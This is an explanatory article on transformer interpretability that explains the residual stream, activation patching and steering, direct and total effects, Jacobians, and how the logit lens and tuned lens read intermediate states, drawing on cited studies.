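# The logit lens and its successors: from reading the next token to estimating the effects of an intervention

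## What happens inside a transformer between the input and the next token?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Almost all large language models today are transformers, which build the prediction gradually through a stack of layers. Between layers, the unfinished prediction exists only as long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers contain. Tools called lenses turn the numbers at a chosen layer into a ranked list of words. The earliest, the logit lens, does this by applying the model's output step to numbers from before the last layer. Later lenses also produce a list of words, but the list shows something different, such as which words would become more likely if someone changed the numbers slightly. Comparing the lenses requires knowing how the model turns the numbers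 into a word and what happens when an experimenter changes them partway through the computation.

### One token's way through the layers

A competent model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Different models split text in different places. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

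An embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the row for the last token, "of", becomes the starting vector at the last position. OpenAI's GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's place in the text. The largest version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers (nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT*, 2020). Each layer takes in a 1,600-number vector and returns another of the same length.

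A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what the layer's attention part adds, and $m_\ell$ is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls the equation to show that the vector at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) takes this perspective from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has its own residual stream, whose value at a given layer has several names, including activation,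 hidden state and state.

Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions, since the MLP works on each position separately. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a weight for the current position and for each earlier one, and these weights sum to one. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum of the resulting vectors and adds it to the current position's stream. The embedding of "of" contains nothing about Italy, so for the model to predict "Rome" at that position, attention has to bring the information over from the positions of "Colosseum".

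Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. So if an experimenter changes the vector at position $t$, the outputs at $t$ and at every later position may change, but the outputs before $t$ stay exactly the same. The change can reach later positions only if it is made before the last attention layer. After that layer, a change at $t$ affects only the output at $t$.

"Outputs" is plural because the model predicts the next token at every position of the prompt, not just at the end. You can't see this in a chat window, and it confused several of the thirteen philosophy graduate students in a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran. To write a longer text, the model appends its new token to the input and runs again.

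### From the last vector to a probability

After the final layer three operations remain, and all the lenses make some use of them.

The first is normalization, which puts vectors of different lengths on a common scale. In the version that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out, RMSNorm, the model divides the vector by the root of the mean of its squared entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor:

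$$\text{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\,G, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i z_i^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in $z$, and $G$ represents the learned factors. This step gives the same output for the states (2, 1) and (4, 2), because they point in the same direction and differ only in length. GPT-2 uses an older variant, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset. Modern models also normalize the input to each attention and MLP part, which the addition formula above leaves out.

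The model then applies the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. To compute a token's logit, or raw score, the model multiplies the normalized state by that token's vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

Suppose a toy model knows only two words and its residual stream is two numbers wide. The unembedding row for "cat" is (1, 0) and the row for "dog" is (0, 1). The state after normalization is (2, 1). Then

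- the logit of "cat" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2,
- the logit of "dog" is 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.

Softmax, the last operation, turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. For "cat" that gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent, which leaves 27 percent for "dog". Logits of 12 and 11 would have given the same percentages because, as Ferrando and colleagues note, only the differences between logits matter.

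Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is a multiplication, one can also split a logit into shares. If an attention head had added (0.5, 0) to the toy state, it would have contributed 0.5 of the 2 points for "cat". In a real model, the split is exact only if one holds the normalization's divisor at its value from the run, as McGrath and colleagues do.

### Changing the state during a run

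In an intervention, an experimenter changes an activation during a run and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. Interventions matter for lenses because the later layers don't necessarily use a word that one can read out of a state.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They run the model on the first prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the second, overwrite one activation with the saved one, and measure how far the logits move from "Rome" to "Paris". They repeat this for other layers and positions. In a clear example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model predicts "Paris" when the layer-20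 state at "Tower" in an Eiffel Tower prompt is copied into the Colosseum run at the same layer.

The choice of prompts determines what such an experiment can find. It locates where the model handles landmarks if the other prompt names the Louvre, or where it handles language if the other prompt is the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro". It cannot detect the handling of anything the two prompts share. Copying an activation from the run with the desired answer into the other run tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce that answer, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether the answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests can disagree. If either of two components can do a job alone, disabling one doesn't change the answer, but restoring one in a run where both have failed brings the answer back.

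Steering keeps the existing activation and adds a vector to it:

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ sets the direction of the intervention, and the number $\alpha$ sets its strength. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) obtained such vectors by subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another at the same layer. For example, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added a multiple of the result while the model processed another prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer of the largest version of GPT-2, over 90 percent of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without steering.

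That success rate rose until layer 6 and then fell, though the same kind of vector was used throughout. The effect of adding a vector depends on the layer where it is added. It also depends on the text. An experimenter can reuse one fixed vector in many contexts, but, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, its effect on the output varies with the state it is added to and the computation that follows.

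### Direct and total effects

A change to the residual stream can affect the output in two ways. Layers only add to the stream, so the change itself carries through to the unembedding. Later layers also take the changed stream as input, so they may add something different from what they would have added otherwise. The direct effect includes only the first of these, and the total effect includes both.

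The toy model can show how much the direct and total effects may differ. In this example, there is no normalization, the state is (1, 1), and one layer remains. That layer squares the second number and adds the result to the first, so the final state is (2, 1) and "cat" has a probability of 73 percent. Adding (0, 1) to the state before the layer pushes it along the unembedding row for "dog". If the layer's contribution stayed the same, the final state would be (2, 2) and the two words would tie. But the layer now squares 2 instead of 1, so it adds 4 instead of 1, and the final state is (5, 2). The push towards "dog" therefore raises the probability of "cat" to 95 percent. In logits, the direct effect is 0 for "cat" and +1 for "dog", while the total effect is +3 for "cat" and +1 for "dog".

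McGrath and colleagues similarly define the direct effect as the difference in the output when one activation is changed and all the others are held at their original values. A change can therefore have a direct effect only at its own position, because it can affect later positions only through attention.

They also compared the two quantities in a 7-billion-parameter language model answering 1,209 factual prompts. They measured the total effect by replacing a layer's output with its output on other prompts, and the direct effect by passing the layer's output straight through the unembedding. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though replacing a layer's output should also disrupt the later layers that rely on it. When they knocked out attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, and some late MLPs that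 normally lower the leading token's logit lowered it less. This self-repair was strongest in the middle of the network, where it restored roughly 70 percent of the lost logit. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows how to calculate how much later components compensate for the removal of a single head. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up about 0.3.

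Ordinary activation patching measures total effects, since the model recomputes everything after the patch. Researchers use path patching to isolate the effect along one route, passing the changed activation to a single later component and the original to the others.

### The Jacobian, or how to predict a small change

We can always find the total effect of a change by making it and running the rest of the model. But each run measures the effect of only one change, and a vector of 1,600 numbers can be changed in infinitely many directions. With calculus, we can approximate the effects of all small changes at once.

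For a function of one variable, the approximation uses the slope. The toy layer squares a number, and the slope of the squaring function at 1 is 2, so a small change in the input should change the output by about twice as much. Increasing the input from 1 to 1.1 raises the square from 1 to 1.21, a change of 0.21, while the slope predicts 0.2. The approximation is less accurate for the larger step from 1 to 2, where the slope predicts a change of 2 and the square rises by 3.

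When the input and the output are vectors, there is one slope for each pairing of an output number with an input number. The Jacobian is the matrix that collects them, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The toy layer turns the state $(x, y)$ into $(x + y^2,\ y)$. At the state (1, 1) its Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row means that the first output moves one for one with $x$ and twice as fast as $y$. The bottom row means that the second output does not change with $x$ and moves one for one with $y$. Multiplying the matrix by a small push predicts the resulting change in the outputs. For a push of (0, 0.1), the prediction is (0.2, 0.1), close to the true change of (0.21, 0.1). For the full push of (0, 1), the prediction is (2, 1), and the true change is (3, 1).

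The two 1s on the diagonal come from the residual stream, which carries $x$ and $y$ through unchanged. With only these entries, the matrix would give the direct effect. The 2 in the corner comes from the layer's response, and including it makes the matrix approximate the total effect. This entry depends on the state, and at (1, 3) it would be 6.

In a transformer, we can take the Jacobian of the final residual stream, at position $t$ or any later position, with respect to the residual stream at $t$ in a middle layer. For the largest version of GPT-2, each such Jacobian is a 1,600 × 1,600 matrix whose entries change with the prompt, the layer and the pair of positions.

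## What does the logit lens read, and why does it work at all?

The logit lens needs no derivatives, because it skips the later layers altogether. It takes the state after some intermediate layer and feeds it straight into the three operations that normally follow the last one:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the model's final normalization and $W_U$ is its unembedding matrix. The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers usually print only the top token for each layer and position, in a grid coloured by probability or rank. The lens has no parameters of its own, so it requires no training.

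To see exactly what the formula computes, write the final state as the intermediate state plus everything that the later layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_k + m_k)$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the logit lens by setting this sum to zero. So the lens gives the prediction the model would make at this position if all later layers added nothing. After the last layer, no layers remain, so the lens gives the model's output.

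The later layers can change the prediction a lot. In the earlier toy model, the last layer adds the square of the second number to the first. At the state (1, 1), the logit lens gives "cat" and "dog" 50 percent each, while the model's output gives "cat" 73 percent. The push of (0, 1) moves the state to (1, 2), where the lens gives "dog" 73 percent but the model's output gives "cat" 95 percent. The lens captures the push's direct effect on the output but misses its effect through the last layer.

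A lens reading also differs from a layer's share of the final logit. The lens reads renormalized partial sums, whereas the shares measure each layer's contribution separately (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026, *Surrogate Fidelity*). A layer that changed the state from (2, 1) to (4, 2) would contribute to both logits, but normalization would keep the lens reading the same.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

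The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, applying it to the largest GPT-2 (1,558 million parameters) with part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as input. In the earliest layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. The guesses usually became fairly good somewhere in the middle of the network, and the remaining layers refined them.

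The lens's readings converge on whatever the model finally outputs, whether or not it is correct. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens read "oreceptor" at some layers before the model settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it read "million" and later a comma, although the next word in the abstract was "billion".

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the lens applied to a token's embedding returns that token with a probability close to 1. But right after the first layer, the reading seemed closer to the final output than to the input. This surprised nostalgebraist, because one might expect the reading to change gradually from input to output across the layers. In the post, nostalgebraist took this to mean that the model does not keep its inputs around, and suggested that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space".

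Copying a rare word should be hard for such a model. In another test, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the very last layers, where it rose to the top. The model must have kept enough information somewhere to copy the word even while its rank was low.

The claim that inputs vanish at once rested on a measure called KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

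$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and becomes very large when $q$ gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under $p$. The post plotted it with the final output as $p$ and each layer's reading as $q$. It dropped sharply after the first layer and then declined smoothly.

A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that KL divergence is not a distance, because it changes when $p$ and $q$ are swapped. Suppose the final output gives two tokens 50 percent each, and the reading of the input gives them 99.9 and 0.1 percent. The divergence is about 4 bits with the output as $p$, and about 1 bit with the input as $p$. The reading of an input embedding is always this lopsided, so the original plot made the input look extremely far from everything else.

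nostalgebraist accepted the point and added plots with the input as $p$. There was still a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. The input tokens also kept fairly high ranks, often in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. Some tokens survived better than others, and the first "plasma" in the text survived strikingly well. Perhaps early layers preserve rare words so that later positions can copy them, although the post concedes that this does not explain why "G" and "PT" fared no better in the abstract. The corrected finding, then, is that the input quickly drops out of the top guesses while the state keeps a good deal of information about it.

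### Why intermediate states make sense to the output step

The definition of a transformer doesn't guarantee that its intermediate states are readable. nostalgebraist gives the counterexample of a model that could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but also rotate the state arbitrarily at every layer. The next layer can take the rotation into account, so no information is lost, but applying the unembedding to the rotated state no longer gives a meaningful result. In the toy model, a quarter turn takes the state (2, 1) to (−1, 2), which the lens reads as "dog" at 95 percent. If the last layer turns the state back, the model still outputs "cat".

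The post offers two reasons why real models don't do this. The first is the residual connection, which leaves the coordinates alone when a layer adds nothing. To rotate the state, a layer has to learn the exact difference between the rotated vector and the original. The second is weight decay, a penalty on the squares of a model's weights that most developers apply during training. Because the weights are squared, one big change is penalized more than many small changes that add up to it. If a change of size 1 needs a weight of 1, the penalty is 1, but if ten layers each contribute 0.1, the total penalty is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Together, these would keep the layers in roughly the same coordinates and have them change the state gradually.

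This explanation was plausible but had no experimental support. Belrose and colleagues later found some in Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They compared each layer's update with the direction in which the prediction error rises fastest. In every layer, the update pointed at least slightly away from that direction in at least 95 percent of cases. The alignment was weak, with cosine similarities never larger than 0.05 in size (1 would mean the same direction), but much stronger than between random vectors. They also deleted layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other barely hurt the predictions, which fits the idea of many small steps in shared coordinates. But deleting one layer is a gentler test than the lens, which in effect deletes all the later layers at once, and some of the robustness may be due to self-repair.

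As nostalgebraist pointed out, the story also doesn't explain why the input drops out so abruptly. If every layer changes the state only a little, the first layer should too. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens. The same vector represents "plasma" as an input and as a prediction, so a state that stayed close to its input would predict that the token repeats.

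*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model uses one matrix for both input and output, the output role mostly shapes it. Lopardo and colleagues compared two versions of the open model OLMo-1B, one with a shared matrix and one with separate input and output matrices. After the best linear alignment, the shared matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output matrix and 0.53 with the separate input matrix. They attribute this to early training, when the matrix receives much stronger corrections from the output side. The first layers of such a model therefore receive vectors shaped for predicting tokens and must convert them into a form useful for processing text. This could be why the first layer changes so much, but Lopardo and colleagues did not test that explanation on GPT-2, and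 the two versions of OLMo also differed in their training data.

The unembedding matrix is learned during training, so a reading depends on the matrix as well as on the state. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a last-layer state from early in training favours the ungrammatical "is" when read through the unembedding of that time, but favours "are" when read through the unembedding of the finished model.

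### Where it breaks down

GPT-2 was an unusually easy case for the logit lens. The lens revealed little in GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3. In the 2.7-billion-parameter version, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In 2021, nostalgebraist had tried passing the intermediate state of these models through the last layer before the unembedding, but this helped only partly.

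The lens fails differently on the open models BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the top token in more than half of the layers is often the input token itself. GPT-2 showed the reverse, so the input token's disappearance there can't be a general property of transformers. A word in the grid may therefore be a guess about the next token in one model and a leftover of the current token in another, and the grid doesn't show which.

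The logit lens could fail because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, the residual stream has no built-in coordinates. Each layer can store a concept along any direction that works for the layers after it, and only the last few layers have to match the unembedding. Residual connections make it harder to change coordinates between layers, but not impossible.

Belrose and colleagues call the result representational drift and measured it in Pythia 12B. For each layer they computed a covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the state vary together across many texts, and compared these matrices between layers. Two entries with extremely large variance, which appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison at first. After they removed these entries, the similarity between layers declined steadily with distance. The statistics often changed sharply at the final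 layer, the only one whose coordinates the unembedding is sure to match.

Even without drift, setting the later updates to zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Suppose the later layers of the toy model add (−2, 0) on every text. A state of (2, 1) then becomes (0, 1), and the model gives "dog" a probability of 73 percent. The lens leaves out this update, so it gives "cat" 73 percent instead. It would overrate "cat" in this way on every text, and a researcher might mistake this constant bias for an early prediction.

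Real models show the same kind of bias. To measure it, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens at a given layer and once for the model's output. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would agree for every token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By comparison, the outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits.

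Because of this bias, a sequence of lens readings isn't a record of a model revising its beliefs, at least in a model as biased as GPT-Neo. nostalgebraist described the readings as what GPT "believes" after each layer. But a rational believer can't know in advance which way the next piece of evidence will move its belief, since otherwise it would already have changed that belief. Anyone who knows the bias of the lens can predict from the earlier readings which tokens will gain probability by the last layer.

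Not every common word in the early layers is an artefact, however, because a very common word is a sensible guess when there is little context to go on. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a trained version of the lens that removes most of this bias. The ten most frequent tokens still made up over 75 percent of the top guesses at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80 percent of those early guesses changed by the last layer.

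Some researchers deal with the problem by ignoring the early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which examines how models handle languages written in different scripts, uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers, where word fragments in Latin letters become readable.

### A blank readout

The state may contain the right answer even if that answer never appears among the top tokens at any layer. Multiplying by the unembedding preserves the information, because the 50,257 scores are generally enough to recover the 1,600 numbers they were computed from, apart from what normalization removed. But people look only at the top-scoring tokens, and a fact appears there only if the state stores it along the direction that the unembedding assigns to its name.

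In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) asked the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, to give the first letter of a word. Even at the best layer, the logit lens had the correct letter among its top ten tokens for only 8 percent of the words. Nadaf then trained a probe, a small neural network that takes in the state and outputs the letter, and tested it on words outside its training data. At layer 38, the probe had the correct letter in its top ten for 91 percent of them.

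A powerful probe can score well without finding anything, so Nadaf trained an identical one on randomly shuffled answers. It reached 35 percent, about what ten guesses among 26 letters would give. The control mattered more in a task about the colours of objects, where the probes scored between 82 and 88 percent on all six models. The shuffled versions did at least as well, because a handful of colour words covers most of the answers, so Nadaf rightly counted none of these results as successes.

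The same paper compares the lens with steering, and the evidence is mixed. Adding a suitable vector at layer 4 got Llama-3.1-8B to name the capitals of countries with 88 percent accuracy, while the lens found the capital in its top ten for at most 6 percent of the unsteered prompts. But the 6 percent comes from layer 32, the model's last, where the lens gives the model's own output. So without steering, the model itself rarely ranked the capital among its ten most likely next tokens. Nadaf also counted a capital anywhere in the first five tokens of the steered text, but scored the lens on a single token.

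Some of the steering vectors made a model put verbs into the past tense or translate English words into Spanish with over 90 percent accuracy. When applied directly to these vectors, the logit lens gave top tokens that were fragments such as "deo" and "aber", and on average fewer than 4 percent of the top fifty tokens were correct answers to the task. A direction can evidently have a large effect on a model's output even when the logit lens decodes it as gibberish.

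A model's internal state can hold a lot of information beyond the next token, even when the answer is a single word. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to image-and-text models and asked whether a given object, such as a blue sphere, was present. Simple linear classifiers could recover nearly everything about the scene from the residual stream, including the number and colours of objects that the question didn't mention. The final logits of "Yes" and "No", by contrast, contained mostly information relevant to the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image.

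### A clear readout

A word at the top of the list shows that the state aligns with that word's row in the unembedding. Later layers may ignore this part of the state, remove it or, like the last layer of the toy model, use the same numbers to promote a different word. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers several times, therefore treats the logit lens as evidence about what a state represents and uses interventions to test whether the model relies on that information.

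The lens is still popular because it takes almost no compute and often reveals something the output doesn't. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) applies it to a voice model that processes speech while the user is still talking. After the user had said "explain their", the lens decoded "pro" from intermediate layers, and the user's next word was "pros". Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, used it to track the right answer's rank across GPT-2's layers on questions about several documents. The gap between the layer where the right answer first ranked top and the layer where it stayed there was widest when the relevant document was in the middle.

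Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, rely more heavily on the lens. They tested whether a model can detect tampering with its activations. While Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, processed the first turn of a conversation, they added a vector for a concept such as "death" or "bread" to layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. Any trace of the injection had to come from what the model had stored about the first turn.

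The model's output barely differed between the two cases, with a 0.3 percent probability of "yes" after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. The logit lens readings, however, diverged from about layer 48, and around layers 58 to 62 the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent after an injection. The last two or three layers then sharply reduced it. When the researchers added a text to the prompt about how a model might detect such changes, more of the signal reached the output, and the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 percent after an injection and 0.8 percent without one.

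The lens's bias towards certain tokens is less of a worry here than usual, because the comparison is between two runs at the same layer and a constant preference for "yes" would show up in both. It is harder to rule out that any disturbance makes the model more likely to say "yes". Injections hardly affected questions with obvious answers, but they shifted the answers to some confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. But a general shift towards "yes" could not explain the results of a separate test, in which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list. The readings at layer 62 identified several of the nine concepts far more often than chance, though never "cats" or "bread".

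The late drop also appeared in two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. From layer 60 alone, one would have expected the Qwen-32B model to answer with a confident "yes", but by default it answered "no". The readings don't show whether the last layers suppress the signal or merely write over it. To find out, one would have to change the state at layer 60 and run the rest of the model.

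## Does training a translator for each layer repair the logit lens?

In the toy model, two of the logit lens's failures have simple remedies. If the later layers add (−2, 0) on every text, we can add (−2, 0) to the state before reading it. If some layer has given the state a quarter turn, we can turn it back. In a real model nobody knows the right correction in advance, so Belrose and colleagues trained one for each layer. They call the result the tuned lens:

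$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer, and the vector $b_\ell$ represents what the later layers add on average. Multiplying by a matrix and then adding a constant vector is an affine map, and Belrose and colleagues call each of their maps a translator. If a translator leaves its input unchanged, the result is the same as the logit lens.

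An affine map can't reproduce everything the later layers do. For example, the toy layer adds the square of the second number, $y$, to the first number, $x$. If $y$ is always 1 or 3 in the training texts, the rule $x + 4y - 3$ matches the layer exactly on those texts. But on a new text where $y$ is 2, the rule gives $x + 5$ instead of the layer's $x + 4$. A translator is a best fit to its training texts, and how well it fits other texts depends on how nonlinear the later layers are.

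### How a translator learns

The model stays frozen during training, and only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ change. At each position in a text, the training program compares the model's final prediction with the lens's reading at layer $\ell$. It then adjusts the translator to reduce the average KL divergence between them:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

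Each translator initially leaves its input unchanged, so its predictions before training match those of the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. When possible, they used held-out text from the same source as the model's training data. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

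An alternative to translators is to train a new unembedding for each layer. For the largest GPT-2, this requires about 80 million numbers per layer, compared with 2.6 million for a translator's matrix. In tests, the new unembeddings needed much more training and often predicted worse.

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the actual next token. GPT-2, for example, failed to predict the word "billion" in the GPT-3 abstract. Training on the actual text would reward a lens for extracting that word anyway, even if the model never used the information that made this possible. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses both kinds of target. It gives language models sequences from simple random processes, for which the correct next-token probabilities can be calculated, and trains some tuned lenses to match those probabilities and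 others to match the model's own output. The paper warns that lenses trained on the correct probabilities may reveal mechanisms that the model doesn't use.

### What improved

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM models with about a hundred million to 20 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the predictions fit the text better. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in all these model families. In Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, its perplexity also varied less from model to model.

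The contrast is clearest in GPT-Neo-2.7B. Given part of the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. With a translator applied first, plausible next words appeared in the earlier layers too. Both lenses used nostalgebraist's earlier fix, which keeps the model's last layer.

On the same model, the tuned lens was also much less biased towards certain tokens. Its training should have this effect, because a constant preference for the wrong tokens increases the divergence on every text, and adjusting $b_\ell$ easily removes it. The lower bias makes it more reasonable to treat the readings as a developing prediction, although a lens can be right on average over all texts and still err predictably on one kind, such as computer code.

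*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that in the middle of a network, the logit lens decoded with 5 to 8 percent accuracy, while a learned linear lens reached 30 to 36 percent. The learned lens added little in the deepest layers, which the logit lens could already read.

If the translators repair drift in the coordinates, a translator trained for one layer should also work on layers with similar coordinates. Belrose and colleagues tested this in Pythia 12B. Translators usually performed almost as well on nearby layers, and the drop in performance tended to be smaller when the two layers' covariance matrices were more similar (rank correlation −0.78). This fits the drift explanation but doesn't establish it, because nearby layers also have nearly the same computation remaining after them.

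Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA 13B further. Combined with Vicuna's unembedding, they did about as well on a set of conversations as translators trained on Vicuna. On general text, they increased the divergence from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte.

### Do the lens and the model rely on the same directions?

A trained lens can match the model's predictions by relying on a direction in the state that correlates with the final answer but that no later layer uses. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affect the lens, a method they call causal basis extraction, and then checked whether those directions also affect the model.

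It starts by measuring how much a direction influences the lens. The researchers erase the direction by replacing the state's component along it with the average component over many texts, then compute how much the lens's reading changes. Suppose the first number of the toy state (2, 1) is 1 on average. Erasing it gives (1, 1), and the logit lens's reading for "cat" drops from 73 to 50 percent, a KL divergence of 0.16 bits. The direction's influence is this divergence averaged over many states. They use the average instead of zero because a state with a zero there may be unlike anything the model normally produces.

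An optimization program then searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens. It repeats the search, each time looking for the most influential direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. The researchers then erase each direction from the model's own state, at all positions at once, and run the remaining layers to measure how much the model's output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rankings of directions by influence on the lens and on the model agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The model was more sensitive than the lens, since erasing even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model, so there was no sign that the lens relied on features this model ignores.

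Belrose and colleagues also tested whether an intervention changes the lens's output and the model's output in similar ways, since both can change a lot but differently. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they replaced the part of the state along the ten most influential directions with the same part from another text chosen at random. They then compared the shifts in the lens's probabilities with the shifts in the model's. The shifts were more similar in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

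### The missing intermediate step

Training a translator on the model's final output keeps it from learning things the model never computes, but the translator can still learn things the model computes only in later layers.

To complete the prompt "The Colosseum is in a country whose currency is the", a model could first identify Italy and then look up its currency. Suppose the first number in a toy state stands for "Italy" and the second for "euro", and the unembedding uses them directly as logits. At a middle layer, the state is (2, 0). The later layers look up the currency and change the state to (0, 2), so the model predicts "euro" with a probability of 88 percent.

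At the middle layer, the logit lens assigns 88 percent to "Italy", which is what the state contains, but this output is far from the final prediction. Swapping the two numbers reduces the divergence to zero, so training pushes the translator toward this swap. The tuned lens then gives "euro" as the top token instead of "Italy", even though the model has not yet looked up the currency at that layer.

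This lens would still pass both causal tests. Erasing the first number removes both the lens's evidence for "euro" and the input that the model's lookup needs, so the two outputs change in the same way. The tests show that the lens uses the same directions as the model, but they can't show that the words it prints describe what the state represents at that layer.

Barez and colleagues warn in their survey that the tuned lens may obscure intermediate steps, and that it skips them more aggressively than the logit lens does. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a reason in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). To explain why the Jacobian lens, a newer tool that uses derivatives, should better show what a state contains now, he compares it with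 linear regression, which fits the best linear rule for predicting one quantity from another.

Regression predicts what the final layer will probably contain when the model is processing, say, basketball. That prediction covers whatever usually goes along with basketball, including things that only later layers compute. A derivative shows what the model would become more likely to say if the basketball part of the state were very slightly stronger on an arbitrary prompt.

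The difference shows up even in a tiny example. Suppose the later layers compute the logit of "euro" from the first number alone, but the second number equals the first on every training text. A regression could put all its weight on either number, or split it between them, and fit equally well. The derivative is 1 for the first number and 0 for the second, because changing the second number alone has no effect. (Under special conditions, regression and averaged derivatives do give the same matrix.)

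Nanda describes the tuned lens as a regression from one residual stream to another, but the original tuned lens is trained by comparing output distributions. This difference doesn't weaken the criticism, because both objectives reward the use of any information that predicts the outcome.

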